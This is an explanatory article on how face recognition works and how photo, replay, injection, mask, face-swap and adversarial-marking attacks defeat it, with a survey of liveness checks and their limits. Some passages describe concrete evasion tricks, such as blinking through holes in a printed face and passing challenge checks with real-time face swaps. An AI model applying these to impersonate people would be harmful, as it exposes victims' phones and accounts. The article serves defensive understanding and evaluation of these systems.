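# Photo and replay attacks on face recognition, and the case for robustness to physical manipulation

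## How face recognition works, and how a photograph can pass it

Face recognition is the automated comparison of face images to decide whose face they show. Phones use it to unlock and to approve payments, border gates use it to compare travellers with their passport photographs, and banks use it to check customers they never meet in person. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) distinguishes two forms by the number of comparisons. Identification compares one face with many stored faces and returns the best match, if there is one. Verification, which a phone performs when it unlocks for its owner, compares a face with a single claimed identity and returns yes or no.

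All of these systems compare pictures, and a good picture of a face looks much like the image a camera would take of the face itself, so it may match nearly as well. In a photo attack, the attacker holds a still picture of the target up to the camera, on paper or on a screen. In a replay attack, the attacker shows the camera an earlier recording of the target. The two terms overlap. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021) uses "replay" only for video, while other authors also use it for a still picture on a tablet.

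### From a face to a number

Users must enrol before the system can verify them. During enrolment, the user faces the camera, and the software computes a compact description of the face from one or more images and stores it as the reference. At each later attempt, the software computes a description from a new image and compares it with the reference.

The software first detects the face, using a neural network to draw a box around it, and discards everything outside the box. It then aligns the face by locating landmarks, such as the eyes, nose and mouth, and rotating and scaling the crop until they sit in standard positions. Kilany and Mahfouz cite a test in which alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known recognition network, from 98.87 to 99.63 per cent, removing about two thirds of the errors.

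A second network turns the aligned crop into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector or an embedding. In a system built on ArcFace, a common training method, the original scene holds about two million pixel values, the aligned face has 12,544 pixels, and the vector has 512 numbers (da Hora, 2026, *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*).

The numbers in the vector get their meaning from training, and none of them stands for a feature a person could name, such as the width of the nose. Developers train the network on labelled photographs of many people, adjusting it until two images of the same person give vectors that point in nearly the same direction and images of different people give vectors that point in clearly different directions. Because photographs of the same person differ in pose, lighting and expression, and glasses or hair may cover part of the face, training makes the vector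 insensitive to these differences.

The last step is a comparison of directions. Most current systems use cosine similarity, which for a new vector x and an enrolled vector y is

S = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of their lengths, so the score depends only on the angle between them. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A system may hold more than one reference. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026) describes a design that computes the cosine against every enrolment vector and takes a percentile of the results as the score for that video frame.

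The system accepts a face if its score reaches a set threshold. *City Sentinel* (2026), a design for city surveillance, reports a match when the score is above 0.35, a threshold its developers set by experiment.

### Two ways to get a match wrong

Two images of the same person never give exactly the same vector, because light, angle and sensor noise change each time. The threshold has to allow for this variation, and wherever the developer sets it, the system will get some comparisons wrong. The false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that the system fails to match. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that it matches. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

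NIST, the US standards agency, sets rules for logging in to government services in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). They require a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 or better and recommend a false non-match rate below 5 per cent. Current matchers do far better in tests. In March 2026 the trade news site Biometric Update reported on NIST's ongoing comparison of more than 350 algorithms, which by default allows one false match in a million. Iris ID's entry, which ranked just above the middle of the field, had a false non-match rate of 1.08 per cent in its best category.

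False match rates don't account for deliberate attacks. NIST's *False Match Rate (FMR)* entry defines the rate over "zero-effort" impostor attempts, in which strangers present their own faces and do nothing to resemble the target. The international standard for accuracy testing also excludes deliberate attacks, as iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* notes in its summary. A system can therefore have a false match rate of one in a million and still accept every decent photograph of its users. NIST allows biometrics only a limited role in logging in, and the first reason it gives is that the false match rate doesn't account for active impersonation.

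### Why the picture passes

Some invented scores show the problem. Take the threshold of 0.35 and put three things in front of the camera in turn.

| In front of the camera | Score | Angle between vectors | Decision at 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enrolled user, live | 0.72 | 44° | Accept |
| A printed photograph of the user | 0.65 | 49° | Accept |
| A stranger, live | 0.05 | 87° | Reject |

The threshold corresponds to an angle of about 70 degrees, and the print falls well within it. Paper dulls the contrast and the second exposure loses some detail, which slightly lowers the print's score. But the network was trained to disregard variation such as dull light and slight blur. Cropping also helps the attacker. da Hora, whose objection to face recognition is political and goes well beyond security, points out that cropping removes the body, the surroundings and other people from what the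 system compares. In a photo attack, it may also remove the edge of the paper and the hand holding it.

The matcher correctly identifies the face on the paper as the user's, with a score of 0.65. The mistake comes in the next step, when the system infers that the user must be present because the camera has captured the user's face.

A stricter threshold is a poor remedy. To reject the print, the developer would have to raise the threshold above 0.65, say to 0.70. The live user would then pass by only 0.02, and would fail whenever bad light lowered the score to 0.60. A better matcher may not help either, because a network that copes better with blur and poor light will tend to give the print a higher score, closer to the live one. The system needs a separate test of whether a live person is present, called a liveness check. Without one, a high-quality print can be enough to defeat the system,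 as Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues note and laboratory measurements support.

### Neither secret nor replaceable

A password works because other people do not know it, but people show their faces to everyone they meet. NIST states that "Biometric characteristics do not constitute secrets". In *Presentation Attack Detection Methods for Face Recognition Systems*, Ramachandra and Busch (2017) demonstrate how little work an attacker needs to do by making two kinds of print and a tablet display from a picture on a social media site. An attacker can also photograph the target from a distance, without the target noticing.

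The victim also cannot change their face after a photograph of it circulates, as they could change a leaked password. Some systems can cancel a stored reference and issue a different one, though NIST finds the availability of such schemes limited. These schemes guard against theft from the database but not against a photo attack, because a replacement reference computed from the same face would still match a photograph of that face.

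Limits on the number of attempts, the usual defence against password guessing, also do little against a photograph, because someone with a picture that scores 0.65 needs only one attempt. NIST caps consecutive failures at 50 for a face system without a liveness check. If 50 different strangers each tried once, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being accepted, one of them would get in about once in 200 such series.

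In response, NIST permits a biometric only in combination with a physical device that the user holds, requires that users always have another way to log in, and makes a liveness check compulsory for faces. Dorothy Denning gave an earlier, more ambitious answer in 2001: "It Is 'Liveness', Not Secrecy, That Counts." The biometrics researcher Schuckers (2025) still shows that line to audiences. On this view, a public face or a stolen picture does no harm if the system can tell a copy from a person, so security depends on how well it can do that.

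### At the camera, on the network, inside the software

The general term for an attack at the camera is a presentation attack. ISO/IEC 30107, *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines it as a "presentation to the biometric capture subsystem" made "with the goal of interfering with the operation of the biometric system". For faces, the capture subsystem is the camera and its parts. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) quotes a longer wording, under which the attacker may present either an artefact or "human characteristics". The term therefore covers live people who alter their own faces to mislead the system, as well as copies of a face.

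ISO/IEC calls the defence presentation attack detection (PAD) and treats liveness detection as one subset of it. It adds that PAD cannot infer what the person in front of the camera intends. Whether something is an attack depends on intent, but the software can detect only physical signs.

"Replay" has a second meaning in computer security, and the two kinds of attack need different defences. NIST's *Glossary* defines a replay attack as one in which the attacker resends messages recorded from an earlier exchange between a user and a server. The standard defence is a nonce, a value the server never uses twice. If a banking app signs each face image together with a fresh nonce, a recorded message fails because it carries an old one. This defence doesn't stop an attacker who plays an old video to the phone's camera on a tablet, because the camera takes a new image of the video and the app signs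 that image with a fresh nonce.

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a false image or video straight into the software, for instance through a virtual camera, a program that imitates a real one. Ngan and colleagues note that on personal devices the two are hard to tell apart. Most of the defences come from ordinary computer security, such as signed proof of which sensor took the image. Ramachandra and Busch list nine points at which someone can attack a face recognition system. The first is the sensor, which someone can attack with a photograph and no knowledge of how the system works. Attacks at the other eight points, which include swapping the captured image, the vector, the stored reference or the final decision, require access to the system's internals.

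Standards bodies treat presentation attacks and injection attacks separately. ISO/IEC 30107 covers only attacks at the capture device, while a separate document, summarised in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, covers injection. A good result in a presentation attack test is therefore not evidence that a system resists injection.

### Impersonation and evasion

An attacker at the camera is attempting either impersonation or evasion. In impersonation, they want the system to accept them as a particular other person, typically to unlock that person's phone or access their bank account. In evasion, they want the system not to recognise them, perhaps because a casino or a police force has them on a watchlist. ISO/IEC calls the two kinds of attacker impostors and concealers, and Kilany and Mahfouz call evasion "obfuscation".

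Evasion is usually easier than impersonation, as the invented scores illustrate. A stranger who scores 0.05 against the target must raise that score to 0.35, which means moving the vector towards one specific person. Someone who would score 0.72 against their own record must lower that score below 0.35, and can do so by moving the vector in any direction. Ngan and colleagues observe that a successful impersonator also evades, since looking like someone else includes not looking like oneself. But a person can evade without impersonating anyone, for example by wearing a scarf over the face, which may defeat a watchlist but will not unlock anyone's phone.

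Impersonation is the main threat to verification systems, because a person who fails to match just stays locked out. Part 3 of the standard, which covers testing and reporting (ISO/IEC, 2023), mentions an exception. Someone forced to unlock a device may want the system to reject them.

### Counting errors under attack

A liveness check makes two kinds of error, and the standard defines a rate for each. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attack presentations that the check wrongly classes as genuine. If testers present 200 printed photographs and the check passes 10, the APCER for prints is 10/200, or 5 per cent. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that the check wrongly classes as attacks. If the check classes 15 of 500 genuine presentations as attacks, the BPCER is 15/500, or 3 per cent.

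A stricter check lowers the APCER and raises the BPCER, so neither figure means much alone. Ngan and colleagues contrast a border gate, where attacks are rare and every false alarm takes up an officer's time, with access to a bank account, where one missed attack may be expensive. The gate's operator would keep the BPCER low and tolerate some missed attacks, while the bank would keep the APCER low and tolerate more false alarms.

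Both rates measure only the liveness check, whereas the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) measures the whole system. It is the share of impersonation attack presentations in which the system accepts the attacker as the target. Of the same 200 prints, ten got past the liveness check. If two of those were too poor to match the user, the system would accept eight, and the IAPAR would be 8/200, or 4 per cent. NIST recommends a value below 7 per cent. *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024) lists IAPAR next to IAPMR, an earlier name with "match" in place of "accept", which many papers still use.

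ISO/IEC defines APCER and IAPAR separately for each "species" of attack, meaning each way of making the thing the attacker presents, and gives an example of how an average across species can mislead. In the example, testers try ten species on two systems, 100 times each. The first system detects 90 per cent of the attacks overall, and the second detects 85 per cent. But the first detects every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so an attacker who discovers the tenth gets in every time. The second detects 85 per cent of the attacks from each species, so it is more secure unless something else blocks the tenth species.

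The standard also warns against treating these rates as fixed properties of a product. An APCER above zero shows that the attack can work, and a more skilled tester with the same materials might get a higher rate. Nobody can assemble a representative sample of all possible attacks, so a rate measured on one set may not hold for another.

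## What liveness checks measure and what they leave unchecked

A phone's liveness check detects life indirectly, by measuring a feature that normally comes with a live face, such as blinking, a protruding nose or a faint pulse in the skin. The check works only while the attacker's copy lacks that feature. A video can include blinking, and a mask can have a protruding nose, so a check that stops one type of attack may do nothing against another.

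In a passive liveness check, the user only has to look at the camera. In an active check, either the user does something, such as turning their head, or the device does something, such as flashing a light.

### Surface texture and screen patterns

In a photo attack, the camera takes a picture of a picture, and this extra step leaves traces. Paper has fibres and dots of ink, and it narrows the range between the darkest and brightest parts of the face. A screen has a regular grid of pixels, which can interfere with the camera's grid of light sensors and produce wavy bands called moiré.

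Early methods measured such traces with hand-written formulas. One common method, local binary patterns, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, writing 1 for a neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for a darker one. The eight digits form one of 256 codes, and a count of how often each code occurs describes the texture of the face. A classifier then separates the counts typical of skin from those typical of paper. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues report that the field has since generally moved to neural networks, which learn patterns from labelled images of genuine faces and attacks.

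Raha and Chae (2025), in *Robust Face Liveness Detection for Biometric Authentication using Single Image*, built a small network of this kind, with about 170,000 adjustable numbers compared with many millions in large vision networks. It classifies a single picture as "genuine" or "attack". They trained it partly on loose crops, which keep some of the surroundings, such as the room behind a live user or the paper or screen around a copy.

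Their network takes images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Ink dots and fine moiré can hardly show at that size, so the network probably relies more on colour, contrast and the surroundings than on fine texture. Capturing fine texture requires sharp images and decent light, as Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues point out, and a phone in a dim room may provide neither.

All texture checks assume that a copy leaves a visible trace, and that the trace resembles those in the training images. An unfamiliar kind of paper or display may leave a different trace, so a check may miss even a fake that a person could spot at once. An attacker can also remove the background cue by hiding the borders of the paper or display.

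### Blinking and head movement

A still photograph doesn't blink, so some liveness checks look for blinks. The software locates points around each eye and divides the height of the opening by its width. With a live face, this ratio stays fairly steady while the eye is open and drops sharply for a fraction of a second when the lid closes, but with a print it stays constant.

Head movement provides a second signal. A head has depth, so when it turns, the tip of the nose shifts relative to the cheeks and ears, whereas tilting a flat photograph only stretches or squeezes the whole picture. A related method compares the movement of the face with that of the background. A real user's head moves independently of the wall behind it, but if an attacker holds up a photograph that includes some of its original background, the face and background move together. Complete stillness is also suspicious because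 it suggests a print on a stand.

These checks work only if the copy can't move like a face. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues describe a simple way around the blink test, in which the attacker cuts holes in a printed face and blinks through them. A replayed video can pass without this trick because it already contains the target's own blinks and head turns. To reject a recording, the system has to request something that the recording is unlikely to contain.

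### Random challenges as a test of freshness

A random challenge, like a nonce, tests whether the response is fresh. The app picks a short sequence of movements, the user performs them within a time limit, and the software checks that the head angles and the shapes of the eyes and mouth match the request.

Suppose the app draws three moves, with repeats allowed, from four: turn left, turn right, blink, and open the mouth. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible sequences, so an attacker with one fixed recording has a 1 in 64 chance of matching the one drawn. Over ten attempts, each with a new draw, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (63/64)¹⁰, or about 15 per cent. If the app never repeats a move, only 24 sequences are possible, and a recording of one of them has a 1 in 24 chance on each attempt.

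Commercial settings can be weaker than this. In *Seeing is Living?* (2022), Li, Wang and colleagues studied six vendors whose liveness services other companies build into their apps. One vendor offered these four moves but requested only one by default, which gives a fixed recording a 1 in 4 chance of matching the request.

The odds also hold only if the attacker must choose the recording before the app announces the sequence. Li and colleagues filmed volunteers performing each move separately, then joined the right clips once they knew the sequence and used them to drive a deepfake made from one photograph of the target. The joins didn't matter because none of the vendors' services checked whether each frame followed naturally from the last. The researchers found that random sequences added only marginal security. With one face-swapping method, up to 80 per cent of the fakes passed both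 the liveness check and the face match of one service. They sent these videos straight to the services, so the result applies more to injection than to a screen held up to a camera.

Spoken challenges had a similar weakness. Several services asked users to read random digits aloud but checked the sound and the face separately, so a synthetic voice over an unrelated video of a moving mouth could pass. One vendor advertised lip-reading, but its service accepted a video in which the lips never moved. Another vendor compared the lips with the digits and rejected every mismatched video. Li and colleagues got past this check by filming someone saying the right digits and transferring the mouth movement to the target's face.

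In a security protocol, only someone with the secret key can compute the right reply to a nonce. A face challenge, such as an instruction to turn left, requires no secret, so a correct reply shows only that something is responding now. It could be the user, another person or a piece of software.

### From Virtual U to live face swaps

In *Virtual U*, Xu, Price and colleagues (2016) built a textured three-dimensional model of a target's face from a handful of social media photos and showed it on the screen of a virtual reality device. The model could smile or raise an eyebrow. As the device moved, the software redrew the face from the new angle, so the nose shifted against the cheeks as it would on a real head. The attack worked against several face authentication systems, including some with motion and liveness checks.

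Xu and colleagues concluded that a system that relies only on colour images and camera motion is vulnerable to this kind of attack unless it adds another source of data that it can verify. Their model still appeared on a flat, glowing screen, which a sensor that measures depth or infrared reflection might detect. The study is therefore strong evidence against treating motion and expression as proof of a live face, but it provides much less evidence about checks that use extra hardware.

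Such attacks now take less work. Li and colleagues needed one photograph in 2022. By October 2026, Firc, Drtil and colleagues could run freely available face-swap tools in real time on one consumer graphics card (*Not All Challenges Are Equal*, 2026). Such a tool replaces the attacker's face with the target's in every frame while keeping the attacker's movements. When the attacker does what the app requests, the swapped face does the same, so the 1 in 64 chance no longer matters.

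Firc and colleagues tested whether challenges can still help in another way, by forcing the tool into poses it draws badly. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 attack sessions, and a network trained on other kinds of fake scored each frame for signs of manipulation. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a random attack session gets a more suspicious score than a random genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.878 while people sat still for two seconds and averaged 0.988 over the random moves that followed.

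Turning the head seemed to help detection, while changing expression made no clear difference. Covering part of the face with a hand made one tool, FaceFusion, harder to detect than sitting still did, with an AUC of 0.840 against 0.910. This is probably because FaceFusion has a setting that leaves a hand in front of the face untouched, although Firc and colleagues didn't test it with the setting off. The study used only six people and two tools, so the order of the moves could easily change in a larger one. The attackers fed the video in through a virtual camera. Someone showing the same swap on a tablet would also have to keep the check from detecting traces of the screen.

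Delay may also reveal a live face swap. Genuine users took a median of 3.1 seconds to satisfy each request, compared with 4.0 and 3.6 seconds for the two tools, because the software needs time to draw the face and pass it on. *A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (Kably, 2026) proposes a more elaborate timing check for eye-based systems. A dot moves unpredictably across the screen while its brightness changes. A live eye follows the dot after roughly 150 milliseconds, and the pupil narrows about 290 milliseconds after the light increases, so the software checks that both responses occur and neither comes too late.

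Kably tested this only in simulation, with no people and no real deepfakes. A fake that added 50 milliseconds of delay was easy to separate from a live eye (an AUC of about 0.95). At 25 milliseconds, the AUC was 0.717 for one round and 0.966 for the average of ten. With no added delay, it stayed at about 0.5, which is chance, however many rounds the simulation ran. Timing checks therefore work only while attackers' computers are too slow to produce a fake without a detectable delay. Kably also describes an attack that timing checks would not catch, in which a live accomplice watches the moving dot and the attacker relays the accomplice's eyes to the sensor, so that the response is live but comes from the wrong person.

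### Depth

A photograph is flat, or at most gently curved, and a face is not. Two cameras a short distance apart can measure this, because a near object shifts more between the two views than a distant one. The distance Z to a point is

Z = f B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras and d is the shift in pixels. Take an f of 1,000 pixels and cameras 2.5 centimetres apart. A cheek at 40 centimetres shifts by 62.5 pixels, and the tip of a nose 2.5 centimetres closer shifts by 66.7. On a photograph held square to the cameras, nose and cheek shift by the same amount.

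Other devices replace one of the cameras with a projector that throws a known pattern of infrared dots onto the face. The software measures how far each dot is from its expected place and applies the same geometry. This works even on smooth skin, where matching points may be hard to find in images from two ordinary cameras. A time-of-flight sensor measures how long light takes to reach the face and return. Light covers the extra 5 centimetres to the cheek and back in about 170 trillionths of a second, so many sensors emit light of rapidly varying brightness and measure how far the returning pattern lags behind.

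The software can fit a flat surface through the face in a map of distances and measure how far the features stick out from it, or it can pass the map to a neural network. Some networks avoid the cost of a depth sensor by estimating depth from a single colour picture. They infer depth from shading and outline, both of which a good photograph reproduces.

True depth measurement rules out flat prints and tablets, including a tablet that displays a live face swap. A three-dimensional mask can still pass because it has the shape of a face. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues regard depth as ineffective against realistic masks, though these cost more and usually require pictures of the target from several angles. They also mention a much cheaper attack on basic depth checks, in which the attacker sticks a photograph to a T-shirt or plastic bag and wears it over their face, so that the photograph takes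 on some of the face's shape.

### Near-infrared reflection

Near-infrared light lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Many cameras can record it, and a small lamp on the device can supply it in the dark. Displays emit almost no near-infrared light, so a tablet showing a convincing face may look dark and blank to an infrared camera. Prints are less predictable because some inks fade or vanish in near-infrared light while others stay dark, depending on the pigment.

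A system can pass the infrared image to a network, as with texture, or compare how strongly the surface reflects light at two wavelengths. The ratio of the two readings depends mostly on the material, because distance affects both in much the same way. Skin has a characteristic ratio because its water, blood and pigment absorb some wavelengths more than others.

Infrared liveness checks rely on the assumption that no copy reflects infrared light as skin does. This holds well for replays on ordinary screens, but it may not hold for a print that keeps its contrast in the infrared or a mask whose surface resembles skin at the wavelengths in use. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues wrote in 2021 that checks with special sensors tended to detect attacks well but remained unpopular because of their cost. That cost matters less on a phone that already has an infrared camera.

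### Coloured flashes from the screen

A phone without extra sensors can use its screen as a lamp. The screen shows a random series of colours, the front camera records the face, and the software checks whether the reflected light changes in the same order. The survey *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) calls the series a colour verification code. The code works as a challenge, but the user doesn't have to respond, because the software only needs the light reflected from the skin.

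The software separates the screen's light from the room's by subtraction. In a simple model, the brightness I of a point on the face under a flash of strength L is

I = r (A + L cos θ)

where r is the share of light that the surface reflects, A is the light from the room and θ is the angle at which the flash strikes the surface. Subtracting the image under one flash from the image under another gives

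I₁ − I₂ = r (L₁ − L₂) cos θ

and the room light A drops out. The angle θ remains, and with it some information about shape. On a real face θ changes a great deal between the forehead and the side of the nose, while on flat paper it hardly changes.

Shape matters because paper also turns red under red light. A check that compared only the colours would catch a replayed video, because it was recorded under other lighting, but could accept a printed photo. *Face Flashing* (2018) combined two tests for this reason. A neural network checked the shape of the face from the reflected light, and regression models checked that the reflections arrived at the right moments. Its security argument is that an attacker has no time to produce a false reflection before the next colour appears.

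Like Kably's design, this check relies on attackers being slow. A solid mask has roughly the right shape and reflects each flash at once without computing anything, so the check would then depend on how much the mask's surface differs from skin. Strong daylight is an everyday problem because a phone screen adds little light to it, which leaves the difference between the two images too small to distinguish from the camera's noise.

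### The pulse seen in skin colour

Each heartbeat sends more blood into the small vessels of the face. Blood absorbs green light strongly, so the skin darkens, too little for people to notice but enough for a camera to detect over many frames. To find the pulse, software averages the colour of an area such as the forehead or cheeks in each frame, removes slow drifts in brightness, and calculates how much of the remaining variation falls at each frequency. A clear peak at about 1.2 cycles per second corresponds to a heart rate of 72 beats per minute. Researchers call this technique remote photoplethysmography.

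Checking for a pulse in video of the face works well against masks, since a mask may have the right depth and texture but no blood, but the check takes time. A recording of T seconds can't distinguish frequencies much closer than 1/T, so ten seconds of video can distinguish heart rates about 6 beats per minute apart, while one second contains hardly more than a single beat. Few people would wait ten seconds to unlock a phone, although they might when opening a bank account. Movement, flickering lamps and poor cameras can also hide the pulse signal or imitate it.

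A pulse-based liveness check assumes that only living skin shows a regular change of colour. A video of the target may show the same change, because the original camera recorded it. Compression often removes such faint changes, but the system's designer cannot control how well the attacker's copy preserves them.

### Event cameras and involuntary movement

Two proposals from 2026 look for cues that are harder to copy. *Event-based Liveness Detection using Temporal Ocular Dynamics* (Mastropasqua, Bugueno-Cordova and colleagues, 2026) uses an event camera, in which each pixel separately outputs a signal within millionths of a second whenever its brightness changes enough, instead of the camera taking whole pictures at fixed intervals. When a real eye darts to a new target, which often takes 20 to 80 milliseconds, the signals arrive in a continuous stream. A replayed video shows the same movement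 as a few frames, so the signals arrive in bursts at the frame rate.

Mastropasqua and colleagues replayed recordings of 17 people on a single 60 Hz screen and trained networks to separate replays from originals. The best network classified 95.37 per cent correctly, compared with 92.15 per cent for one using ordinary colour frames. That gap is small given that the evaluation covered only about a fifth of the 17 people. The sensor is promising, but its only test so far is narrow and included no prints or masks. The researchers also warn that an attacker could use a brighter screen or add in-between frames to make the timing look more natural.

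Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026), in *A-Live*, use a phone's motion sensors instead of its camera to detect tiny involuntary movements of the hand holding it. From one second of readings, the software calculates about 50 statistics on how irregular the motion is and how its energy divides between frequencies, and a set of decision trees uses them to classify the motion as human or not. All three authors work for Aerendir, which developed the method. In 101,000 trials on remotely operated phones and tablets in commercial testing centres, the software wrongly reported a human 9 times. It rejected every attempt in which a rig of electric motors shook the phone, and it wrongly rejected 21 of 5,500 genuine trials.

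These figures are good, but they don't measure resistance to photo or replay attacks, because no trial involved a photograph or replayed video of a face. Someone who holds a picture up to a stolen phone normally has the phone in the other hand, and that hand trembles like anyone else's, so the live human the method detects may well be the attacker. The method could still expose a script running on a phone in a rack.

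### Two conditions for acceptance

A liveness check says nothing about identity, and a matcher says nothing about presence, so a secure system has to require both. If M is the match score and L is now the liveness score, each with its own threshold, the rule is:

accept only if M ≥ match threshold and L ≥ liveness threshold

This example extends the earlier invented scores with a liveness threshold of 0.50 and one more person, a stranger whose altered appearance has raised the match score.

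| In front of the camera | Match (needs 0.35) | Liveness (needs 0.50) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The enrolled user, live | 0.72 | 0.90 | Accept |
| A printed photograph of the user | 0.65 | 0.10 | Reject |
| A stranger, live | 0.05 | 0.93 | Reject |
| A stranger with an altered appearance, live | 0.40 | 0.88 | Accept |

Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues describe two ways to apply the rule. In a serial arrangement, the liveness check runs first and the matcher processes only faces that pass. In a parallel arrangement, both run at once and the system merges their scores into one. Merging is faster but can weaken the rule, because a high score from one makes up for a low score from the other. With a plain average, the unaltered stranger in the table gets 0.49 despite barely matching the user.

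Both scores must also come from the same face. If the system checked one person for liveness and matched a frame showing another, an attacker could perform the moves and then hold up a photograph. Firc and colleagues' system reduces this risk by storing the vector from the first usable frame and comparing frames with it for the rest of the session. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* describes the simpler precaution, for online identity checks, of refusing any picture with more than one face.

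Most attackers have real difficulty with either the matcher or the liveness check, but not both. A good photograph passes the matcher almost every time, so its success depends on the liveness check. A live attacker with an altered face almost always passes the liveness check and has to fool the matcher instead. Genuine users, however, are affected by the errors of both. If the matcher wrongly rejects 1 per cent of their attempts and the liveness check independently rejects another 3 per cent, the system rejects about 4 per cent.

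Adding more liveness checks doesn't change that second case. Combining depth with infrared and pulse makes attacks with a print or a mask much harder, because a copy that passes one check may fail another. But a live attacker has real skin, a real nose and a real pulse, and can turn left on request. The measurements are then all correct, and so is the conclusion that a live person is present, even though that person isn't the user.

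### What might still show on an altered face

Some checks could still pick up what the attacker has added. The table lists what each check could physically detect, but only tests can show whether a given product reacts.

| Check | What it might register | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Texture network | The edge, gloss or ink dots of a sticker; heavy make-up | Anything unlike the attacks in its training images |
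| Depth | Thick spectacle frames, a built-up nose | Flat stickers, make-up and projected light |
| Near-infrared | Ink, plastic or pigment that reflects unlike skin | Materials close to skin at the wavelengths in use; patterns of purely visible light |
| Coloured flashes | A patch with the wrong tint or a sharp highlight | Small patches, if the software judges the face as a whole |
| Pulse | A covered area with no change of colour | Small patches, if enough bare skin remains |
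| Blinks, movement and random challenges | Objects that cover the eyes or mouth, or slip as the head turns | Nearly everything else |

Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues expect texture and colour methods to detect make-up fairly easily, but consider plastic surgery very hard to detect because the result is a real face. Ordinary objects fall between the two in difficulty. They are hard to screen out because genuine users also unlock their phones in thick-framed glasses, in stage make-up or with a plaster on the cheek. A check strict enough to refuse every foreign object would also refuse many genuine users, raising the BPCER. The software may also be unable to distinguish glasses worn to deceive it from ordinary reading glasses.

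A neural network's liveness judgement depends largely on how the developer labelled the training images. In Raha and Chae's data, the attack videos showed prints, screens and printed masks on a mannequin's head, and every live person was labelled genuine, so their network had no examples showing that a live face could be an attack.

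## How markings on a live face can change whom the system recognises

A live attacker who passes the liveness check still has to match the target. In the invented scores used so far, a stranger scores 0.05 and needs 0.35 to match. Ordinary glasses or make-up would shift that score slightly, in no particular direction. An adversarial marking is a pattern worn on, stuck to or projected onto a live face, whose colours the attacker has computed to push the score in a chosen direction.

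The method comes from research on adversarial examples. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, use the term for any input that an attacker designs to make a model make a mistake. Many other researchers restrict it to changes too small for people to see. Kilany and Mahfouz take this narrower view and group eyeglasses with masks and replayed videos rather than with adversarial examples. Printed glasses are visible, so they count as adversarial examples only in the broad sense.

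### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the effect with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the attacker changes pixel i by δᵢ, the score changes by

ΔS = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Suppose the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. The best choice is to brighten every pixel that has a positive weight and darken every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full ε. All the terms are then positive, and the total is

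ΔS = ε m n

where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of pixels.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and markings change 400 pixels by 0.5 each, always in the direction that raises the score. If the weights on those pixels have an average absolute value of 0.002, the markings add 0.5 × 0.002 × 400 = 0.40. This raises the stranger's score from 0.05 to 0.45, above the threshold of 0.35, although each changed pixel adds only 0.001 on average.

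The attack depends on correctly choosing whether to brighten or darken each pixel. If the attacker chose at random for the same 400 pixels, most of the effects would cancel out. With equal weights, the typical total would be 0.5 × 0.002 × √400 = 0.02, a twentieth of the computed pattern's effect. This is why wearing brightly coloured glasses doesn't normally let someone unlock another person's phone.

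Real face recognition networks are not linear, so the effect of one pixel depends on the others. The attacker therefore computes the gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the score, then changes the pixels slightly in the best direction and repeats the process. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are still close enough to linear for the simple linear model to explain their errors. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found instead that the networks were unusually non-linear in the directions that attacks use. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), researchers have not agreed on the cause of these errors. The simple linear model shows how small changes to many pixels can add up, but it can't predict how far a marking would move a real system's score.

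### Control over the scene but not the pixels

An attacker in front of a camera can only choose what to wear or project. The printer, the light and the camera then determine the pixel values, which an attacker able to edit the image file could set exactly.

In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues first attacked face recognition by editing digital images directly. They needed to change the pixels of the face by only 1.7 on average, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. When they printed a pattern and scanned it, the average error was 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times as large, so printing would obscure a change as small as the digital one.

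*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a "virtual-to-real-to-virtual" process that loses information at both steps. When a digital pattern is printed or projected, a printer may blur fine detail, paper and silk hold ink differently, and a projector's flicker affects how much of the pattern a camera records. When the camera turns the pattern back into a digital image, the result depends on the camera's resolution, the distance, the angle and the light.

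If these steps lose half the effect in the toy case, the gain falls from 0.40 to 0.20, the stranger scores 0.25 and the attack fails. The attacker needs a gain of 0.30, so at least three quarters of the effect must remain. The attacker could instead cover more of the face. Marking 600 pixels rather than 400 would just reach the threshold with half the effect lost, but the marking would be more conspicuous.

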